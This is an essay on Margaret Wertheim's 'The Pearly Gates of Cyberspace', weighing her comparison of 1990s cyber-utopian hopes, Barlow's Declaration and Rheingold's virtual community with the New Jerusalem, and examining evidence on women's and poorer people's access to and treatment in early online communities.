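# Margaret Wertheim on cyber-utopianism, the New Jerusalem and the limits of virtual community

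## What did 1990s writers promise of cyberspace, and who was Wertheim to answer them?

Cyber-utopianism is the belief that computer networks will by their nature produce freer, more equal and more harmonious communities. It peaked in the 1990s, when the internet was moving from universities and government laboratories into private homes. Margaret Wertheim, an Australian-born science writer living in Los Angeles, published an early book-length criticism of it, *The Pearly Gates of Cyberspace* (1999). Edwards (2000), reviewing the book for The Christian Century, took her thesis to be that cyberspace had become, for some people, a technological substitute for heaven.

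Wertheim has degrees in pure and applied physics from the University of Queensland and in pure mathematics and computing from the University of Sydney. In 1988 she wrote and directed an interactive public-health programme on laser disc, so she had worked with new media as well as written about them. In her first book, *Pythagoras' Trousers* (1995), a history of physics, religion and relations between the sexes, she tried to explain why physics had been so closed to women since the Pythagoreans. She probably came to the internet already wondering who gets left out when people think of their community as a meeting of pure minds.

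Most of the 1999 book is a history of ideas about space, from Dante's heaven and hell through Newton and Einstein to the extra dimensions of later physics. Chris Mitchell noted in his Spike Magazine review that cyberspace does not appear until two thirds of the way through. Wertheim then gives it three chapters, the last of which, "Cyber-Utopia", is about community.

### A network made mostly of text

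The science-fiction writer William Gibson coined the word "cyberspace". Wertheim dates it to his 1984 novel *Neuromancer*, though *The web as exception* (Stevenson, 2013) traces it to 1982 and credits the novel with making it famous. In the 1990s people used it for the shared "place" they seemed to enter when they communicated through computer networks.

Gibson's hero plugs his nervous system into a glowing landscape of data, but real users had a modem, which sent data down a telephone line at 56 kilobits per second at most, even late in the decade. *A Consensual hallucination*, a scholarly chapter on the computing of the period, describes web pages with large images taking several minutes to load. In 1990 only about a third of computers came with a modem, and a fairly ordinary IBM home machine cost between $999 and $1,999.

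So people socialised by typing. Many did it on Usenet, a worldwide system of public discussion groups that predates the web. Newcomers had to learn the local abbreviations, read the group's list of frequently asked questions, and "lurk" for a while, reading without posting. Those who skipped this risked "flaming", or abuse from the regulars.

Others went to MUDs, or multi-user domains, which are text-based online worlds where many people play or talk at once through invented characters. A player made a character by typing a name and a short description. One of Wertheim's examples is Dalgren, "an intelligent mushroom that babbles inanely whenever you approach". Players could also build places. The citizens of Cyberion City, a space station in a MUD called MicroMUSE, built a museum, a university, a planetarium and a rain forest. Wertheim, who discusses MUDs at length, stresses that people who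 spent thousands of hours in them formed real bonds and took on real responsibilities. Writers of the time called such a group a virtual community, because its members knew one another mainly through a computer network.

Few people were online in 1995. The Times Mirror Center's *Technology in the American Household* (1995), a national survey from the middle of that year, found that 14 percent of American adults ever went online from home, work or school, and only 3 percent had ever used the web. Eighteen percent of men went online, compared with 10 percent of women. So did 35 percent of college graduates with family incomes of $50,000 or more, but only 4 percent of people with no education past high school and family incomes below $30,000. *A Consensual hallucination* reports that less than 1 percent of people in each region outside North America were using the internet that year.

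Internet use grew very fast, and by about the time Wertheim's book came out, CBS News reported that 41 percent of American adults were online. But the famous promises date from earlier years, when the online population was small, well educated and disproportionately male. The writers who made those promises had got to know this group, and they could easily have credited the technology with whatever friendliness they found there.

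### What the optimists hoped for

As Wertheim describes the promise, cyberspace would give rise to communities that overcame distance and were "free from the biases of gender, race, and color". *Cyber-Utopia* (2010), a reader's summary of her last chapter, quotes the passage from page 281 of the Virago edition.

Howard Rheingold made the most careful case for community in *The Virtual Community* (1993). He was a journalist and a long-standing member of the WELL, a Californian conferencing system. He started from Ray Oldenburg's argument that people need a home, a workplace and a third place where they gather for company, such as a café, a pub or a town square. Oldenburg thought that communities form through idle talk in such places. The suburb, the car and the shopping mall had done away with many of them. Rheingold suggested that people could perhaps use cyberspace to rebuild what they had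 "lost when the malt shop became a mall" (quoted in Wertheim, Virago edition, p. 282).

Rheingold's "perhaps" marked his claim as a hypothesis, and he knew some of the evidence against it. In the next sentence, which Mediamatic (2000) also printed, he wondered whether cyberspace was "precisely the wrong place to look for the rebirth of community". In a passage that the EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group) put online, he called the WELL an aid and a comfort at some times and an "endless, ugly, long-simmering family brawl" at others.

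Writers expected a network to do better than a suburb partly because it made strangers with shared interests easier to find. Rheingold pointed out that nobody can pick up a telephone and ask for a stranger who wants to talk about Islamic art, but anyone can join a computer conference on the subject. The other reason was that people who communicate by text can't see each other's faces or hear each other's accents. Wertheim quotes Shannon McRae, who studied MUDs and helped to run one, for the view that when boys can play girls and gay people can play straight ones, such labels "become unreliable as markers of identity". When nobody can check a label, it has less effect on how people treat each other. MIT Technology Review's *Dogs and Gods Both Welcome* (1999) said the idea that people could hide their identity online was already a cliché by 1993, the year of the New Yorker cartoon about the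 dog whom nobody on the internet knows to be a dog.

But concealment protects people only while they stay concealed, and it does not reduce the prejudice itself. Still, the hope was not silly, and the optimists could have pointed to some decent evidence. In the 1995 Times Mirror survey, people who went online were more tolerant, for instance of homosexuality, than people of similar background who did not. Almost a quarter of those online had an "online buddy" whom they had never met in person. Of those who used e-mail at work, 69 percent said that it improved communication between the upper and lower ranks. In April 1997, researchers at Georgia Tech asked web users whether going online had made them feel more connected to people who shared their interests. Forty-five percent said they felt more connected, and 2.5 percent said less. None of this proves that the network caused the good effects.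 Tolerant people may have gone online first, and contented users are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about the web.

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, focused more on the individual. Wertheim quotes her description of the internet as "a significant social laboratory" in which people construct and reconstruct the self. One of Turkle's cases that Wertheim cites is Robert, a college freshman whose father's drinking had disrupted his life. He turned to MUDs as an escape, at one point spending more than 120 hours a week online. He then began running a new MUD, which gave him a sense of control, and found that talking about his feelings there helped him do so elsewhere.

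Esther Dyson, a technology entrepreneur, spoke less of escape than of duty. Wertheim quotes her saying that the common task was to "do a better job with the Net" than people had managed offline (p. 282 of the Virago edition). On the next page, Dyson predicts that a glut of information and choice will teach people to value human connection more, and that they will look for it online. Her call to do better is hard to object to, but her prediction could turn out false.

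Some of the people Wertheim quotes saw something spiritual in computers, beyond the promise of community. According to the same reader's summary (2010), her introduction quotes Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine as saying he had "experienced soul-data through silicon", and the philosopher Michael Heim as calling the fascination with computers "more deeply spiritual than utilitarian".

### Barlow's Declaration

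John Perry Barlow, a former Wyoming cattle rancher and Grateful Dead lyricist who had helped to found the EFF, wrote the best-known manifesto of the period. Crick (2017) notes in *21st anniversary of "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace"* that President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act, the first major overhaul of American telecommunications law in more than sixty years, on 8 February 1996. The Act included the Communications Decency Act, which the organisers of an MIT conference that April expected to "greatly limit the electronic availability of sexually explicit materials" (*Conference Proceedings of Virtue and Virtuality*, 1996).

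Barlow, who was in Davos for the World Economic Forum, e-mailed his reply with an angry covering note. In the note he complained that the law would impose a $250,000 penalty for words he had heard senators use in their cafeteria, and would forbid open discussion of abortion. The reply had sixteen short paragraphs modelled on Jefferson's Declaration of Independence, and it spread quickly.

Barlow (1996) begins *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* by arguing that the governments of the "Industrial World" have no right to rule there. Governments get their just powers from the consent of the governed, he argues, and these governments never asked for the consent of the people of cyberspace. He adds that they lack any means of enforcement worth fearing. He also rejects any claim that they own cyberspace because they built it, calling it "an act of nature" that grows through its users'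 collective actions.

Barlow says that many of the problems governments complain of don't exist, and that users will handle the real ones themselves, under a social contract they are still forming. The one law he expects all their cultures to accept is the Golden Rule. He names no court or procedure, and no way to decide between two users who each believe they are following it.

Barlow's claim about bodies is meant to fill this gap. States keep order by physical force, which needs a body to act on. "Our identities have no bodies", he writes, so order online will have to emerge from ethics, enlightened self-interest and concern for the common good. He also argues that legal ideas of property and identity do not apply, since they are based on matter and "There is no matter here". Yet near the end he concedes that users will "continue to consent to your rule over our bodies". This weakens his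 argument a lot, because a government that can fine or jail users has little need to reach their online identities.

Alongside the argument about bodies, Barlow promises that all may enter cyberspace without privilege or prejudice on account of "race, economic power, military force, or station of birth". The list omits sex, and neither "sex" nor "gender" occurs anywhere in the Declaration. The nearest Barlow comes is the phrase "his or her beliefs" in the following sentence. "Station of birth" could be stretched to cover being born female, but the words ordinarily refer to rank. It would be unfair to conclude that he thought women unwelcome, but other versions of the promise did mention gender. Wertheim's wording puts it first, and Stevenson, summing up the hopes of the period, lists it with geography, race and class among the confines that users expected to leave behind.

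Barlow also promises that anyone may express any belief without being coerced into silence. He treats all expression, "from the debasing to the angelic", as a single whole that nobody can sort into good and bad. This leaves people targeted by debasing expression with little protection beyond the manners of other users.

Barlow closes the Declaration by announcing a "civilization of the Mind in Cyberspace" and hoping that it will be "more humane and fair" than what governments have made. He did not accept the utopian label. "I certainly don't claim we're creating a utopia", he had said in a 1995 forum in Harper's Magazine, adding that he loved the physical world and would still be ranching if he could make a living at it. Little of this caution got into the Declaration. He was much surer that the change would be large than that it would be good, and called it "the most transforming technological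 event since the capture of fire" in a remark that Caslon Analytics quotes.

Critics answered quickly. In *The Myth of Digital Nirvana* (1996), David Bennahum pointed out that the Pentagon began funding the network's development in 1969 and that direct federal funding lasted until April 1995, so "an act of nature" is a strange description of it. His newsletter had 2,500 subscribers in 54 countries, some of which were close to war with one another, and he asked what shared values these subscribers could base a social contract on. Stevenson, looking back in 2013, thinks the Declaration was probably the high point of this rhetoric. He also finds it ironic that the idea of information existing apart from matter came from cybernetics, which grew out of wartime research on anti-aircraft guns.

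These are not Wertheim's arguments, and her book is not a reply to Barlow in particular. He plays no part in the chapter where she introduces cyberspace, and the summary of "Cyber-Utopia" mentions Rheingold and Dyson but not him. Like him, she holds that cyberspace is a real place, that it is not made of matter, and that the laws of physics do not describe movement within it. But in her account the early network was publicly funded, first by the Department of Defense and then by the National Science Foundation. She also insists that the self at the keyboard falls ill, feels pain and depends on other people for care, and cannot escape those ties by logging off.

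Wertheim also knew cyberspace through her own use and that of her friends. She had e-mail correspondents around the world, and some of her friends played in MUDs. One found a darker side of herself there, which she felt was more real. Another nearly lost a long relationship because of the hours he spent online. Wertheim welcomed the chance to try on other characters in safety, but in the same passage she warned her readers "not to get too carried away with optimism".

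## Why did she compare these hopes with the New Jerusalem, and why call them an escape?

Wertheim, who was cautious about online optimism, argued that people brought religious hopes to cyberspace because modern science had left no other place for them.

### How the soul lost its place

Medieval Christians believed that people had souls as well as bodies, and their picture of the universe had room for both. Wertheim calls the soul's part of it soul-space. *Lost in Space* (Wertheim, 2014), a later essay on the same history, describes a universe with the earth at the centre and spheres carrying the sun, moon, planets and stars around it. The physical universe ended at the outermost sphere, and the Empyrean, the realm of God and the soul, lay beyond. Dante breaks through that sphere to reach the Empyrean at the end of *The Divine Comedy*. Medieval Christians could imagine something outside the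 physical universe because they thought it had an end.

Wertheim begins her account of the change with painters. In 1267 the friar Roger Bacon advised Pope Clement IV to have artists follow the rules of geometry, so that viewers of a picture of Christ raising Lazarus would feel they were watching it happen. Around 1305 Giotto painted Christ, angels and ordinary people at the same scale, standing on solid ground. Wertheim draws on the art historian Samuel Edgerton, who argued that Europeans learned from such paintings to see space as uniform and geometrical well before physicists described it that way.

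In 1440 a cardinal, Nicholas of Cusa, proposed an unbounded universe in which the stars consist of ordinary matter, like the earth. A century later Copernicus argued that the earth was not at the centre, and Newton then showed that gravity both pulls an apple to the ground and keeps the moon in orbit. If the heavens were the same sort of place as the earth, the physical universe had no obvious boundary. By the end of the eighteenth century scientists generally thought that it was infinite, and so, in Wertheim's words, "there was literally no room left for Heaven".

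Neither Newton nor Descartes wanted this result. Descartes set aside a realm for thought, the *res cogitans*, which mathematical laws would not govern. Newton described space as God's "sensorium", the medium through which God perceives everything. Later generations kept the physics without the theology, which left physicalism, the view that physical reality is all there is. Wertheim also calls this monism. She doesn't think newer physics helps. In theories with ten or eleven dimensions, matter itself is folded space, so reality has even fewer basic ingredients than it had for Newton.

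Wertheim comes close to pointing out a gap in this argument when she says that no medieval scholar believed Heaven lay literally beyond the stars. If Heaven never occupied a region of space, an infinite universe does not rule it out, which is roughly what liberal theologians say. Wertheim replies that a "beyond" is harder to make sense of once physical space has no edge. This is plausible as a claim about what people can picture, but it does not show that physics rules out souls. Metanexus' review of the book raises the opposite doubt, that scientists may have merely shown a dimension to be a fantasy rather than taken a real one away from people.

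Whichever is right, the wish for an immaterial realm survived. Wertheim's evidence includes the 20 million or more people who bought *The Celestine Prophecy*, a novel in which souls cross over to a higher plane. According to *Moderating Our Informational Desires* (2010), a page of chapter summaries by the reader who summarised "Cyber-Utopia", she also describes a precedent for cyberspace in the mystic P. D. Ouspensky, who promised early in the twentieth century that a fourth dimension would bring "mystical wisdom". Cyberspace consists of bits rather than particles, and Wertheim called it "a kind of electronic *res cogitans*" (Virago edition, p. 230). In *Log on, all ye faithful*, McClellan (1998) quoted her as unsurprised that people projected spiritual desires onto it, since Westerners had linked the immaterial with the spiritual for at least 3,000 years. She found it ironic, though, that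 the technology came from the same science that had abolished soul-space.

Wertheim explains why these hopes surfaced when they did by comparing her own time with Rome's decline. In a passage that Edwards quotes, she writes that the promise of a heavenly city had special appeal as the Roman empire fell apart, and that "our 'empire' also appears to be disintegrating". According to the reader's summary of her introduction, the comparison comes from Umberto Eco. Wertheim describes the United States as a society past its peak, unsure of its purpose and looking to religion for grounding.

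This is the weakest part of the explanation. Most scholars date the Book of Revelation to the end of the first century, when Rome was close to the height of its power, so its vision did not depend on the empire collapsing. Wertheim's evidence that the United States was in decline is largely that Americans were full of "'spiritual' yearnings", but those yearnings are what she wants the decline to explain. The American economy was booming at the time, and many of the people with the grandest hopes for cyberspace were extremely confident about the future.

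### The city of Revelation 21

The New Jerusalem appears in the last two chapters of the Bible. The writer, who calls himself John, sees a new heaven and a new earth, then the city "coming down out of heaven from God", in the translation quoted in Jon Katz's Slashdot review. God will live there with his people and wipe away their tears, and there will be no more death, mourning or pain. The city is a cube of gold as clear as glass, about 1,400 miles on each side. Jewels decorate its foundations, and each of its twelve gates is a single pearl, hence the "pearly gates" of Wertheim's title. It needs no sun because the glory of God lights it, and the nations walk by that light.

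Wertheim draws most of the parallels between the New Jerusalem and cyberspace herself. She writes that the promoters of cyberspace, like the early Christians, promise a "haven of radiance and light". On suffering, *Cyber Soul-Space* (2010), the same reader's summary of her seventh chapter, quotes her as saying that Revelation is about transcending "earthly squalor and chaos" and above all "the limitations of the body" (Virago edition, p. 256). In her last chapter she judges the internet against the hope that "men of all nations will walk in harmony" (Virago edition, p. 294), which is close to John's own wording. She also borrows a comparison from the architecture critic Michael Benedikt, who saw both the heavenly city and cyberspace as places of knowledge. The radiance is the least convincing of these parallels, because most virtual communities of the time were typed text on a screen.

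The match is weaker still because in Revelation the city comes down to a renewed earth, where God lives with human beings, while people who dreamed of living in cyberspace wanted to leave it. Wertheim blurs this difference by describing the New Jerusalem as a haven that the followers of Jesus could expect "after death". Many Christians have thought of it that way, so her comparison fits heaven as people commonly imagine it better than it fits the text of Revelation 21.

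Wertheim is much more careful about the body. In a passage that ASU News quotes, she describes fantasies in which people eventually do without their bodies and rebuild themselves entirely in cyberspace. Christians, by contrast, expected God to raise their bodies from the dead. Medieval theologians insisted that the saved would have a "glorified body", free of decay, though they struggled to explain how a body could exist outside space and time. Wertheim makes this point herself, and Edwards, who wrote for a Christian readership, thought Christians could learn from it because they had neglected the resurrection of the body in favor of the immortal soul. The wish to be rid of the body is closer to Gnosticism, a family of ancient movements that regarded the material world as a prison, and Edwards notes that Wertheim draws that parallel too.

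John also keeps people out of the city. He consigns cowards, murderers, idolaters and "all liars" to a lake of fire, and admits only those whose names are in the Lamb's book of life. Barlow's promise that all may enter cyberspace is nearly the opposite. Wertheim told McClellan that in the Middle Ages a person's fate in the spiritual world depended on how they had acted on earth, and she criticized cyberspace for having no such condition. But a heaven that admits everyone is kinder than John's, and someone who objects to John's punishments could reasonably see the change as progress.

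### From God's city to a man-made one

In "Cyber-Utopia" Wertheim moves from the heaven that God gives to the one that people make. She writes that the utopian visions she discusses there come with the idea that man "can create a New Jerusalem here on earth" through his own efforts (Virago edition, p. 284). John's city in Revelation also ends up on earth, so the main difference is that people now build it. Believers in Revelation wait for the city and try to be fit to live in it, whereas utopians have to design it and can get the design wrong.

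She returned to the subject in her essay "Internet Dreaming: A Utopia for All Seasons", published in the collection *Prefiguring Cyberculture* (2002). Darren Tofts, one of the editors, had reviewed her book rather harshly three years earlier. Penn Libraries lists the essay under the heading "On Thomas More's *Utopia* and Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*", and du Preez (2003), in a review of the collection, says that she traces utopian thinking back to More. According to Sean Cubitt's review for Screening the Past, she argues that internet utopias have shifted from More's social justice to Bacon's technical elite, but she sympathises more with a third book, Tommaso Campanella's *The City of the Sun*.

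The three books differ over what makes a society good. In More's, published in 1516, the islanders have no private property and work six hours a day. In Bacon's, published in 1627, the island's most prized institution is a college of researchers who decide which discoveries to reveal. Campanella, writing in 1602, describes a city under a priest-ruler where people hold goods in common and children learn by walking past walls painted with all the sciences. If Cubitt has her argument right, Wertheim thought that the internet's promoters had kept Bacon's faith in clever people with good equipment but dropped More's interest in who owns what and who does the work. This criticism is sharper than the comparison with heaven because it concerns choices that people could make differently.

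### The charge of escapism

Wertheim uses the term "cyber-religiosity" for the quasi-religious hopes that people placed in cyberspace. In her introduction, she writes that some enthusiasts dream of escaping entirely from "the ballast of materiality" (Virago edition, p. 23). The phrase is older than the internet, and she quotes it in her chapter on higher dimensions from the painter Kazimir Malevich, who said his *Black Square* was an attempt to free art from that ballast (p. 196).

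Wertheim describes a selective escape. In a passage that Edwards quotes, she writes that the cyberspace enthusiast "wants his cake and to eat it too", hoping to keep the pleasures of the body and lose its weaknesses, above all death. Aupers and Houtman (2005), in *'Reality Sucks'*, report a mild case from their interviews with computer specialists in Silicon Valley. Gwenny, a programmer, found the online game Ultima Online spiritual because "It's like real life, only better! You don't have to pay the rent." But she also had lots of friends in the game, and it would be odd to call seeing them an escape.

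Wertheim's biggest complaint is that cyber-religiosity offers immortality and a realm beyond sickness without requiring anyone to earn them by behaving well. She called it "religion lite or salvation lite" to McClellan. In the book she traces the idea of an immaterial, mathematical self back to Pythagoras, and adds that even his system would have been spiritually bankrupt without its moral side. She also thinks contempt for the body weakens ties between people. Why help a sick friend, she asks, if he would be better off dead (Virago edition, p. 279)? As an example of this attitude, she cites the commentator Paulina Borsook, who accused Silicon Valley's elite of "cyber-selfishness" towards the physical communities around them.

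Wertheim moves too quickly from what people hope for to how they treat a sick friend. Christians also expect something better after death, yet many have spent their lives nursing the sick. Wertheim can answer that their theologians taught them to value the body. But the Extropians, a Californian group who hoped to move their minds into computers, listed "an indefinite life-span" among their aims, so they hardly thought prolonging life was pointless. People also have reasons to look after each other that don't depend on any view of the afterlife. Wertheim is right that cyber-religiosity contains no moral teaching, but she gives much less reason to think it makes people worse.

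Mind uploading is her clearest case. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Marvin Minsky, a computer scientist at MIT, seriously suggested that a person could live on in a computer. On this view a person is a pattern of information that runs on the brain, so copying the pattern onto a better machine would move the person there. Wertheim calls the result a "cyber-soul", and in *Lost in Space* she describes the fantasy as "nothing more, though a good deal less, than a technological version of Heaven". She also expected it to be dull, since one can read the complete works of Dante or Shakespeare only so many times. The Metanexus reviewer fairly replied that nobody knows which kind of eternity would be more boring. Neither the boredom nor the missing moral code affects whether the copy would really be the same person. If it would, people could want to be uploaded simply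 because they don't want to die, which needs no religious explanation.

### Objections to the comparison

Tofts, in *Okay, how is cyberspace like Heaven* (1999), objected that the parallel was not new, since Benedikt had already written about the heavenly city and Gibson had filled cyberspace with Vodou gods. This is true, but Wertheim quotes Benedikt openly and adds a reason why anyone would want such a place. Tofts also pointed out that she called cyberspace a "new space that simply did not exist before" while likening it to medieval soul-space. The problem is mostly her wording, since a new technology can revive an old division between material and immaterial realms, and elsewhere she corrects enthusiasts who thought that nothing like cyberspace had ever existed. But she adds to the confusion at the end of the book by announcing "a new kind of space".

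His complaint about her vocabulary is more serious. Wertheim calls *The Divine Comedy* "a genuine medieval MUD" and Giotto's chapel a "hyper-linked virtual reality". Because she describes medieval works in the language of the 1990s, some of the resemblance she finds between them and 1990s technology comes from her own wording.

Tofts found Wertheim's sociology the least convincing part of all. Wertheim cited no research for her claims that religious fervour was rising "from Iran to Japan" and that cyberspace had therefore arrived at the right moment. Aupers and Houtman later interviewed people who spoke of feeling like spirits, angels or gods online. One of them, Mark Pesce, said that cyberspace gives people an impulse "to disengage from the suffering that the world is". This shows that the people Wertheim described did exist. But Aupers and Houtman deliberately chose people who saw virtual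 reality as spiritual, so the interviews can't show how common the view was, and Pesce was already one of Wertheim's own examples. The two sociologists also point out that many Silicon Valley pioneers came out of the spiritual and psychedelic counterculture of the 1960s. That more local cause would explain their language without reference to Newton or the fall of Rome.

Physics World's *Soul-searching on the Internet* (1999) is the most hostile of the reviews. The reviewer took Wertheim to have found "the true space for the human soul" in cyberspace, which is a misreading, since she calls the trend "inherently problematic" in her introduction. The reviewer also objected that cyberspace was "Just a bunch of files shifting from one computer to another". Wertheim has a decent reply to this, that cyberspace is emergent, or more than the sum of its parts. A telephone call is just a varying electrical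 signal, but people still quarrel and make up on the telephone.

The same reviewer argued more convincingly that physicists already use many spaces besides the one we walk around in. One example is the Hilbert space of atomic states, an abstract mathematical space in which each point or direction stands for a possible state of a system. The Metanexus reviewer made the related argument that "space" is a metaphor outside physics and geometry, and that Wertheim mistakes the metaphor for the thing. The reviewer suggested that she might never have written the book if people had called the network "cyberium", but then tried to describe the internet without spatial words and kept using "world", "realm" and "domain". Wertheim's defence is that cyberspace is a legitimate and socially important case of space (Norton edition, p. 230), and she lists other accepted uses of the word, including personal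 space, mental space and evolutionary space.

This defence creates a serious problem for her argument. If mental space counts as space, the mind always had a place, and science did not leave it without one. But cyberspace is not a space either if only physical space counts. To keep both halves of her argument, she needs something that cyberspace has and these other spaces lack. The best candidate is her description of it as "a collective mental arena, a space one can share with other minds" (Norton edition, p. 233), since people cannot meet in a Hilbert space. But then cyberspace is special because of the other people in it, and its freedom from the laws of physics matters much less than she suggests.

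## Was everyone welcome in the new community?

If other people are the main attraction of cyberspace, it matters how they treat newcomers. In "Cyber-Utopia" Wertheim grants that women can get into cyberspace, but asks how welcome the "second sex", Simone de Beauvoir's phrase for women, is there. In *Parallel Subaltern Feminist Counterpublics in Cyberspace*, the sociologist Ann Travers (2003) treats access and participation as separate problems, which many writers of the period did not. Problems with participation also differ from one another. Evidence that some women quit discussion groups because of abuse does not show that others stay and never get a reply, and vice versa.

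### Who could get online

The optimists were mostly right about access, at least in rich countries. *Gender and Power in Online Communication* (Herring, 2001) reviews a decade of studies. It cites an estimate that women made up 5 percent of internet users at the start of the 1990s, and a later study that found they were slightly more than half of American web users by 2000. Figures from the 1995 Times Mirror survey imply that more than a third of American adults online were women. These sources don't all count the same thing, but together they show that women's share rose. Herring attributes the rise to home internet providers, easier software and ordinary content such as news and shopping.

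Some critics described an internet with far fewer women. Ziauddin Sardar (1995), a cultural critic Wertheim quotes, wrote in *alt.civilizations.faq* that women were "less than 1%" of people online. He gave no source, and in the same essay he said that 80 to 90 percent of the largest group of users were male, which leaves room for many more women. Travers claimed as late as 2003 that most women on the net were white academic professionals. That can't be right if women were already half of American web users, because there are far too few academics.

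Sardar is much better on money. He estimated that a computer and its accessories cost £2,000 and would be replaced every two years, with a connection adding £180 a year and telephone calls about £500. That comes to nearly £1,700 a year, which he pointed out would feed a family of four in Bangladesh for a year. American households with incomes above $75,000 were three times as likely to own a computer as those on $25,000 to $30,000. Sardar thought this left most black households out, though he noted that Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders were more likely than whites to have a computer at home.

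He also called it a myth that ordinary people would be able to buy better computers for less, because manufacturers dropped each model as soon as it got cheap. This was a bad forecast. In 1998 Wertheim noted that a hundred million people used the internet regularly, and she cited a better forecast, that close to a billion would be online within a decade. Most people in the world now use the internet.

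But as access spreads and more of public life moves onto the network, people who still lack access miss out on more. *Making the Virtual Real* (2007), an essay in The Scholar & Feminist Online, makes this argument about women in poorer countries. Wertheim had seen the start of this at UCLA, which wanted a website for every undergraduate course. She expected that her godson's generation, at least in industrialised countries, would "hardly have a choice about whether to participate".

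### Why hiding the body did not help

Some feminists had shared the hope that women would do well in a medium without bodies. The philosopher Sadie Plant wrote in a 1993 essay, quoted in The New Inquiry's *the posthuman era became a girl*, that many feminists were finding "a wealth of new opportunities" in telecommunications. In *Cyberfeminism*, Hall (1996) called this outlook liberal cyberfeminism and said it imagined the computer as a utopia that does not recognise the division between male and female.

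Wertheim's evidence from MUDs suggests that sex still mattered to users, even though the disguise of a character was supposed to make it irrelevant. Most players were young men, and many of them played female characters, so players had reason to doubt that a female character was played by a woman. This doubt gave some men a pretext for asking, and women often faced harassment from players who wanted them to prove their sex.

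Wertheim also tells the story of "Joan", who joined a chat channel on the CompuServe network in the mid-1980s. Joan said she was a neuropsychologist in her late twenties and that a drunk driver had left her disfigured and unable to speak. She was warm and funny, and women confided in her. She turned out to be Alex, a male New York psychiatrist who had become obsessed with being treated as a woman. The harm came from his successful concealment, since the women would not have told a man the same things. Wertheim says that users took such impersonation for granted a decade later, but that nobody can use a keyboard to completely override the experience of having a male or female body.

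Herring's explanations are more mundane but probably matter more. In the 1990s it took some technical knowledge to post anonymously, and most people in discussion groups used their real names, which made others take them more seriously. Those who did hide their names often revealed their sex by how they wrote. On average, men posted longer messages, stated opinions as facts and used more insults, while women thanked, apologised and qualified more. Readers sometimes caught people posing as the other sex because their messages seemed too grateful for a man or too quarrelsome for a woman.

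Herring says these are averages with plenty of exceptions. She also found that whichever sex was in the minority in a group tended to shift towards the majority's style, which is one reason to see the styles as conventions rather than fixed traits.

Travers objects to equality through disguise. If people can take part as equals only when nobody knows their sex or race, they have to set aside part of who they are and imitate a supposedly neutral participant, who is usually a white middle-class man. This would be true even if the disguise worked perfectly, so it is a stronger objection to the optimists' promise than examples of disguises failing.

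### Leaving, or staying without a reply

Women left online groups because of how men behaved there. In 1993 Herring sent electronic questionnaires to members of mailing lists and found that women were more likely than men to respond to aggression by going quiet or dropping out. In several documented cases, disruptive men forced groups centred on women to disband, move or adopt strict rules. *Women's Virtual Communities* (Voisin, 1995) describes women-only forums that formed in response to sexual harassment, flaming and "virtual rape", and Hall found the same reaction on mailing lists and bulletin boards.

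Sardar quotes a resignation letter from a member of the WELL, where Rheingold was a regular. The member had come across jokes about sex with small children and asked only for someone to move them to a less public part of the system. Several people objected angrily, and Rheingold replied with a First Amendment defence, treating the request as censorship. Others pointed out that the section was labelled "Sick and Disgusting". The letter gives only one side of the quarrel.

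Women were the victims in 84 percent of the cases reported to the group Working to Halt Online Abuse in 2000 and 2001. This is weak evidence of how common harassment was, because the group heard only from people who chose to report it, and women may have been more willing to do so. *Writing Against Harassment* (Gruwell, 2017) reports that 40 percent of internet users had faced harassment, and that women, young adults and racial minorities faced it more often and in worse forms. This supports Wertheim's view that abuse persisted. But people can be harassed and stay online, and women's share of users rose steeply during the years when the complaints began. Aggressive men seem to have driven women out of particular groups far more than off the internet.

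Many of the women who stayed had trouble getting heard. Herring reports that in mixed public groups, women posted fewer messages, got fewer replies from both men and women, and rarely set the topic unless they were a clear majority. Selfe and Meyer published the most useful test in 1991. Members of an academic mailing list experimented on themselves by holding discussions both under their usual conditions and anonymously. Men and people with high status offline dominated both times, although some women said they felt freer to speak anonymously.

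However, Graddol and Swann found in 1989 that men and women took part more equally in an anonymous computer conference at Britain's Open University than they usually did face to face. Both studies come from academic settings, where people may recognise each other's opinions and keep their offline rank. Some researchers therefore expected more equality among strangers in casual chat rooms and MUDs. The badgering that Wertheim describes in MUDs is a reason to doubt that expectation, though it concerns harassment rather than how much anyone got to say.

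According to Herring, women took part more where a moderator limited hostile messages. In online classes where the teacher controlled discussion, they sometimes said more than the men, even if the teacher was a man. She concludes that a group without rules "favors the most aggressive individuals". This is a serious problem for Barlow's promise that all might enter without prejudice, because he expected users to keep order without anyone in charge. Herring's conclusion also helps explain why, in a 1997 survey she cites, men named censorship as the greatest threat to the internet, while women named privacy as their greatest concern.

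### Sardar's charge of conquest

Wertheim also doubted that all cultures were equally welcome, despite what enthusiasts said about pluralism. According to the reader's summary of *Cyber-Utopia*, she cites Sardar's suggestion that cyberspace was "a new form of Western imperialism" (Virago edition, p. 294).

Sardar begins with how promoters of cyberspace described it. In 1990 the magazine Mondo 2000 ran a cover announcing that the rush to colonise cyberspace had begun, and Barlow wrote that Columbus was probably the last person to see so much "usable and unclaimed real estate". Sardar quotes Mary Fuller and Henry Jenkins, who replied that people already lived on the land Columbus saw and claimed it as theirs. They suspected that writers liked the idea of a virtual New World because it had no natives to harm, so they could relive the discovery of America without guilt.

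Sardar thought this talk still had victims, the people whose history it rewrites. In his view, treating Columbus as merely an early version of a computer pioneer implies that the descendants of those he conquered have little to complain about. He also argued that powerful people tell the story of a "frontier" after they have taken control, so that settlers feel free while doing someone else's work. As evidence, he cited the network's military origins and the transfer of its management to three telephone companies, which he compared to the East India Company.

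Sardar called another part of the process the "museumization of the world", a phrase that Wertheim repeats. He argued that once someone has stored a culture in digital form, people can look it over from an armchair, and the copy comes to seem more real than the living culture. Outsiders can then alter the copy to suit themselves. His longest example is the archive in Seville that holds the records of Spain's rule in Latin America. The archive was putting its manuscripts on optical disc, and researchers could remove stains and creases from the on-screen images. Sardar quotes another writer's complaint that this gave a guilty history "a false air of innocence".

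The example is poor because removing a stain from a decree does not change what the decree ordered, and the people who gain most from a scan are those who can't afford to travel to Seville, including many Latin American historians. Sardar has a better case against the CD-ROM encyclopedias of the time, whose editors he accused of repackaging an old story of Western greatness, but editors of printed encyclopedias had done that too. He could also stereotype other cultures himself. He wrote that "traditional societies know nothing of boredom" and offered as proof that Bedouins can sit for hours in the desert.

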